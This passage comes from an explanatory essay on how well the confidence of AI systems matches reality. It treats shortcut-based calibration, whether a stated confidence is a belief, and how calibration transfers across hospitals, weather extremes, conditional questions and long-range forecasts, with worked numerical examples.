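Simulating its own answers could still help a model estimate whether an answer is correct, if those answers vary. A model that would say Canberra in six out of ten attempts and Sydney in four could lower its confidence to reflect the split. Nakkiran and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why base models are calibrated when researchers sample many answers. Such simulation would give the model real but limited self-knowledge, because it would miss every mistake the model makes consistently. It may also not extend to answers that need a lot of reasoning, since Binder's group found that models struggled to predict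 properties of long outputs such as stories.

### Calibration that rests on accidental cues

A model can be calibrated by relying on features that have little to do with the subject. Suppose that on a film site, 80% of reviews with an exclamation mark are positive. A classifier that ignores the words and uses only punctuation can give each of these reviews an 80% chance of being positive and be perfectly calibrated on that site.

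Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for such shortcuts in five older language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to sort texts into categories. They counted a prediction as based on a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were also among the 5% most strongly associated with that category in the data. On a set of news articles, 92% to 97% of predictions met this definition, yet the models' ECE was only about 0.01. The models relied heavily on words such as "President" and "Minister" to identify world news, and misclassified some articles as a result.

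Bihani and Rayz go further and conclude that better calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, which is the paradox in their paper's title. Their figures support this only in part. When judging whether sentences are grammatical, BERT used the most shortcuts and had the lowest ECE, which fits their conclusion. When sorting questions by type, BERT again used the most shortcuts but had by far the highest ECE, at 0.39, compared with 0.02 to 0.11 for the other models. They also define shortcuts broadly, counting "awesome" as a shortcut for recognising a positive review, though a careful human reader would use that word too. The news results do show that a model can have a very low calibration error while relying heavily on shortcuts.

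The same could be true of confidence in answers. If a model's long answers are wrong more often in some test, confidence based on length alone could be calibrated on that test. An outside predictor could learn the same rule and do equally well, so comparing the model with outside predictors can expose this imitation of self-knowledge, but only if someone trains those predictors on the right features.

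### Does the number express a belief?

Calling a model "80% confident" seems to attribute to it a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. Calibration alone can't justify this, because a printed table of how often it rains at each air pressure may also be well calibrated, and nobody thinks the table believes anything.

Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street defend three claims about such descriptions in *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024). Researchers who describe a model as confident generally mean it literally, as a statement of fact about the model. Language models plausibly have credences, but the evidence so far is inconclusive. Even if models have credences, researchers' methods may fail to track them, so most statements about a model's credences could be false.

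Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four criteria for deciding whether something inside a model counts as belief-like. They apply them to internal representations, which are patterns in the network's activity that researchers can try to read with a separate tool:

- Accuracy: the representation should generally be right about things the model could be expected to know.
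- Coherence: it should respect logic and probability, so that a claim and its opposite don't both come out as likely.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

A good calibration record is relevant mainly to accuracy. The rain table would pass the accuracy test within its one subject, but it fails the test of use because nothing the table does depends on its figures. A tester can check coherence by adding up a model's confidences in competing answers, which shouldn't total more than 100%. On unfamiliar datasets, the confidences of the model that Damani and colleagues trained often did. Because this check uses the model's written percentages, a model that fails it may still have a coherent internal representation.

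### When the measures disagree

Suppose a model gives the token "Canberra" a probability of 95%, states 80% confidence when asked, and answers "Canberra" to only six of ten wordings of the question. What we can conclude from these figures depends on what we think a model's confidence is.

If the model has a single credence, these are three measurements of it, and at least two are wrong. Trusting the best calibrated one would be a mistake, because it assumes that the model's beliefs are calibrated, which is what the tester wanted to find out. The model's credences might not match its accuracy, like an overconfident person's, and then a faithful measurement of them would look miscalibrated.

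Kissling and colleagues found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the chosen answer had a calibration error of 0.086. Subtracting the probability of the second most likely answer, which gives the chosen answer's lead, reduced the error to 0.040. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the lead is 20%, but it would be wrong to call 20% the model's degree of belief in the answer it prefers. The lead is better calibrated here because the original probabilities were too high and the subtraction lowered them.

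Training can also change how a model's confidence score relates to whatever lies behind it. Plaut and colleagues found that most of the chat models they tested were overconfident, but the ten most accurate still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 99 of 100 tests. They conclude that training for chat distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. Someone who thinks models have credences could say that the training changed how the model's confidence shows up in its token probabilities, rather than the confidence itself.

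On a more sceptical view, the model has no credence and the three numbers just describe three kinds of behaviour. If that is right, we have no reason to expect the numbers to match, and a user can choose whichever best predicts correct answers.

This view is most convincing for small models. Kissling and colleagues inserted expressions such as "possibly", "certainly" and "I'm 25% confident that" into factual statements and measured how the models' probabilities changed. The smaller models were largely insensitive to these expressions, while the larger ones began to adjust. If a model doesn't connect expressions of doubt with its own probabilities, a percentage it writes probably isn't a report of anything.

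When measures of a model's confidence disagree, Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use suggests finding out which one the model's other behaviour depends on. A tester could check whether stated confidence or token probability better predicts when the model looks up the capital, declines to answer or accepts a bet. If the model's decisions depended on only one measure, that measure would be the best candidate for an expression of belief. The decisions might also depend on different measures in different situations. People can be inconsistent in this way too, as when someone sincerely says that flying is safe and still refuses to board a plane. A stronger test would change the internal representation directly and measure whether the model's stated confidence and its decisions both change as predicted.

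## Whether calibration carries over to untested questions

Every calibration result comes from questions whose answers somebody could check. People often want probabilities for other questions, such as whether a patient at a different hospital is seriously ill or what a new law would do to the economy. Applying the result to those questions assumes that the AI is as well calibrated on them as on the questions that were checked.

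### The assumption behind any transfer

A system that is calibrated on its old, tested cases is also calibrated on new ones if, for every probability p that it uses,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) in the new cases = P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) in the old cases

Calibration carries over to new cases if forecasts at each probability still come true at the same rate, even if the new cases are harder and produce more 50% forecasts. Any difference between the cases researchers tested a system on and the cases people use it on is called a distribution shift, and only some shifts preserve calibration.

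A system can lose its calibration on new cases even if only the base rate changes. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of patients who have an illness and in 20% of those who don't. At one hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, so the sign appears in 160 ill patients and 160 healthy ones. A system that gives a 50% risk to patients with the sign and 5.9% to the rest (40 of 680) is perfectly calibrated there. At a second hospital, only 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. The sign appears in 40 ill patients and 190 healthy ones, so only 17% of the patients given a 50% risk are ill. ECE rises from 0 to 0.11, while AUROC stays at 0.80.

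A hospital that knows its own base rate can adjust the forecasts to it without waiting for outcomes. It multiplies the odds of each forecast by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If the old base rate is 20% and the new one is 5%, that ratio is (0.05/0.95)/(0.2/0.8) = 0.21. A forecast of 50%, which is odds of 1, then becomes odds of 0.21, or 17%.

A hospital can adjust a prediction for a change in how common an illness is only if the sign behind the prediction is still as common among the ill and among the healthy as before. If that has changed too, the hospital needs outcome data from its own patients. Language models can also face this larger shift. On the local Marathi questions that Kale collected, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before answering was 0.56, compared with 0.66 on English trivia. Adjusting for a lower success rate can't make that confidence better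 at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Weather models, which get checked every day

AI weather models have the best supply of feedback. They forecast with an ensemble, a set of runs with slightly different starting conditions or random inputs, and the share of runs in which it rains is the forecast probability of rain. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) began routine use of its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, on 1 July 2025. The system makes 51 forecasts four times a day, each up to 15 days ahead, so each can be scored within about two weeks.

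In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind on weather data up to 2018 and tested it on the weather of 2019. They compared it with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast lead time, and GenCast scored significantly better on 97.4% of them. The score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, such as "above 20 °C" and "above 21 °C".

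GenCast's developers checked its calibration by dividing the ensemble's average spread by the average error of its mean. A ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence and one above 1 underconfidence, and GenCast's was usually close to 1. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), a paper on a competing model, found GenCast mostly underconfident. ECMWF's own model is also underconfident in places. *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*, published by ECMWF, lists too much spread for a range of variables, including temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 km between days 2 and 8.

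Constant checking also catches shifts in input data early. AIFS starts each forecast from a description of the current weather produced by ECMWF's physics-based system. When ECMWF ran the first version of AIFS ENS on test data from a new version of that system, the AIFS ENS forecasts got worse. ECMWF therefore trained a second version of AIFS ENS partly on the new data and introduced the new versions of both systems on the same day, 12 May 2026.

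Good average results don't guarantee good results for every quantity. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI models' errors were typically 5% to 15% smaller than those of the physics-based models, but that the AI models made tropical cyclones too weak. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that, before statistical correction, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was substantially better than its AI ensemble at forecasting wind speed 10 metres above the ground. ECMWF's advisory committee, however, had judged the centre's AI system, AIFS, to be ahead on this variable.

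Record-breaking weather is a harder test because it lies beyond anything in the local training data. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier global study in which AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much. They argue that the study's method made this result likely. The models gave a single forecast and were trained on squared error, which led them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If 36, 38 and 40 °C are equally likely, the best such forecast is 38 °C, which is too low whenever a 40 °C record occurs. Checking only record days will therefore show underestimates even if the forecasts are ideal.

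Ensembles allow a fairer test. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, 97 heat records occurred for every 100 implied by the forecasts of Google's WeatherNext 2, compared with 148 for every 100 implied by those of the physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every run of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9% to 16%, but it then forecast too many records, with only 72 occurring for every 100 implied.

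This is good evidence that calibration can extend beyond past extremes, but it covers only one year, and a single heatwave can break records in many places at once. A record for one place and month may also be ordinary weather somewhere warmer, so the models had probably been trained on similar conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that four AI ensembles kept their advantage for heat and cold, but their advantage for wind shrank as the records became more extreme. In their check of older single forecasts, changing only the data set used as the truth could change which model ranked higher.

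### Sepsis alerts at different hospitals

Hospitals also learn outcomes quickly, but somebody has to collect them at each hospital. In 2018, the US software company Epic released a model that estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65.

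Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that outside tests also found the first version of Epic's sepsis model poorly calibrated. One likely cause is that it used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. The researchers tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they found the score cutoff that would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

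| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that flags 60% of cases | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version of the sepsis model was better than the first at all four health systems. But the same score meant different things at different systems, even though each had already adjusted the model to its own past patients. Michigan and Emory had similar sepsis rates, so the base rate can't explain why one needed a threshold of 14 and the other 37. Scores run from 0 to 100 but aren't percentage risks. At MetroHealth, only 20% of the visits that reached a score of 35 involved sepsis.

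These figures may make the model look better than it is, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, so this bias is less likely to be large.

Calibration can fail even between two hospitals with similar base rates. *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure* fitted a model to 366 patients at one hospital and applied it to 127 at another, where a similar share of patients (23%) returned to hospital within 30 days. The slope and intercept of the best correction, which correspond to a and b in Platt scaling, were 1.00 and 0.00 at the first hospital and 0.81 and −0.53 at the second, so the forecasts for the second hospital were too extreme and generally too high. The second hospital's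 estimates are rough because only 29 of its patients returned. Many hospitals would not notice such a failure. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* found that researchers had assessed calibration for only a third of the models in clinical use that it reviewed.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens, such as the chance of a recession if the opposition wins the next election. It can be scored only if the condition comes true. To compare two policies, a government needs a forecast for each, but it will adopt at most one policy, so at least one of the forecasts can never be scored.

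Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a feature that can forecast both branches together to keep them coherent. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. They were preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap.

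Even a perfectly calibrated conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what. Suppose half of all elections take place in a weak economy. The opposition wins 70% of those elections and 30% of the others. A recession follows 60% of the time if the economy was weak and 10% of the time if it was strong, whoever wins. The calibrated forecasts are then

P(recession | opposition wins) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%

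P(recession | opposition loses) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%

The forecasts differ by 20 points even though the winner has no effect. Asking separately about weak and strong economies removes the difference. The institute's researchers suggested that AI systems could do this for many factors at once. Even ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast. At least one company tries something similar, but Astral Codex Ten reported no known studies of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important common cause.

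### Replaying a simulated world

The institute's *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) addresses the lack of outcomes by testing forecasters on Freeciv, a turn-based strategy game modelled on the *Civilization* series. A forecaster gets a report on the current state of the game and answers questions about its future. The benchmark then continues the game and scores the answers. It can also run paired versions of the same game world that differ in one intervention, and produce examples of rare events.

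Suppose researchers replay a saved game 1,000 times with a certain alliance and 1,000 times without it. If war breaks out in 40% of the first set and 55% of the second, the alliance lowers the risk by about 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The researchers can compare a forecaster's estimate of the alliance's effect directly with this figure, which is impossible for a real alliance.

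If a system is said to understand causal questions, a wrong answer in the game is fair evidence against that claim. Success is harder to interpret, because the game has fixed rules and far fewer relevant factors than a real economy. Astral Codex Ten argues that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may still be similar in both. That is a reasonable working assumption, but results from the game can't establish it.

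### Long-range forecasts

Long-range questions will be answered too late to help anyone choose a forecaster now. Telling the Future mentions that Preseen's AI forecasts whether the NASDAQ index will fall at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030, and which plan in a report about 2040 will come closest to what happens. According to Astral Codex Ten, the one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts looked at human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether AI can do the same.

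One approach is to find questions that resolve sooner and bear on the distant one. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and looked for nearer events that would change their estimates. Suppose a forecaster puts this risk at 5% overall, at 20% if some event happens by 2030, and at 2% if it doesn't. These estimates are consistent only if the forecaster also gives the event a one-in-six chance. Whether the event happens by 2030 will test the one-in-six estimate, but not the 20% or the 2%.

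Another approach is to train a model only on old text, for example from before 1950, and ask it about the following decades. The outcomes are already known, so researchers could score 25-year forecasts immediately. Systematic overconfidence would be evidence against relying on the same method today. A good result would be less conclusive, because a few misdated documents could leak the answers, and people who know what happened would choose the questions. The test would also cover only one period of history and use a model trained on much less text than current ones.

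### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters with good general records have done badly at predicting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the famous mathematical problems known as the Millennium Problems that year.

In a commonly quoted result from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, and subject experts gave 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. This is weaker evidence about calibration than it looks because it leaves out the advances that didn't happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 events and ten occur, the average forecast for those ten is 10%. The experts' average could be higher because they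 gave higher probabilities to everything.

Forecasters disagree about what the misses mean. Some regard them as one large error, because progress in different AI abilities is closely linked, and expect future forecasts to be less biased. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from historical base rates, works badly for AI and that arguing from general trends, such as the gains from larger models, works better. Researchers at the institute said that telling an AI forecaster to assume AI will advance quickly doesn't help, because the forecaster just raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what that assumption implies.

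### Errors that logic can reveal

Researchers can find some errors without any outcomes, by checking whether forecasts fit together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and co-authors, sets out such checks. With F for the forecast probability, they include:

- **Negation:** F(P) + F(not P) = 1.
- **Consequence:** if P implies Q, F(P) ≤ F(Q).
- **And/or:** F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q).

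Suppose a model gives 60% to an event happening by 2050 and, when asked separately, 55% to it not happening by then. These add up to 115%, which is 15 points too high. Lowering both forecasts by 7.5 points, to 52.5% and 47.5%, improves their combined Brier score by 0.011 whether or not the event happens. We therefore know that the original forecasts contain an error 24 years before the 2050 deadline.

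Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one, because a model that gives 50% to every event and 50% to its opposite passes the negation check. In the paper, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores on questions with known answers, with correlations above 0.9 for some checks and much weaker ones for others. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but the correlation may not hold for other kinds of questions or for systems built to be consistent. Forecasting both branches of a conditional question together, as FutureSearch does, should make the two forecasts more consistent with each other, but it can't correct a mistake that affects both.

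### Is a good record evidence about questions nobody can check?

Some of the skills behind a good record should carry over to untested questions. A forecaster who searches thoroughly for evidence and avoids unwarranted certainty about elections will probably do the same for events in 2050. One whose 95% forecasts about elections come true only 60% of the time probably deserves less trust about the more distant future as well. The argument is stronger for systems that have stayed calibrated on an unfamiliar kind of case, as the AI weather models did on record heat.

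The main counterargument is that a method can succeed on checkable questions for reasons that don't apply to other questions. Telling the Future attributes AI's advantage largely to grounding almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis. Base rates help less when there are few similar past cases, which is common for long-range questions and may be true of AI progress. The weaker results on conditional questions also show that skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't automatically carry over.

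The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely the same method is to work on the new questions. Suppose a system's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time on questions that settle within months, and a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that this also holds for 25-year questions. If it doesn't hold, the reader expects such forecasts to come true half the time. The reader should then treat a 90% forecast about 2050 as a 78% forecast (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%).

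Another thousand questions that settle within months would hardly change this figure, because they would barely affect the reader's 70%. It would be more informative to compare the system's calibration on questions that take one month, one year and five years to settle. The reader should lower the 70% if calibration gets steadily worse as questions take longer to settle, and can raise it if calibration stays the same, though they would still be assuming that the pattern continues from five years to 25.
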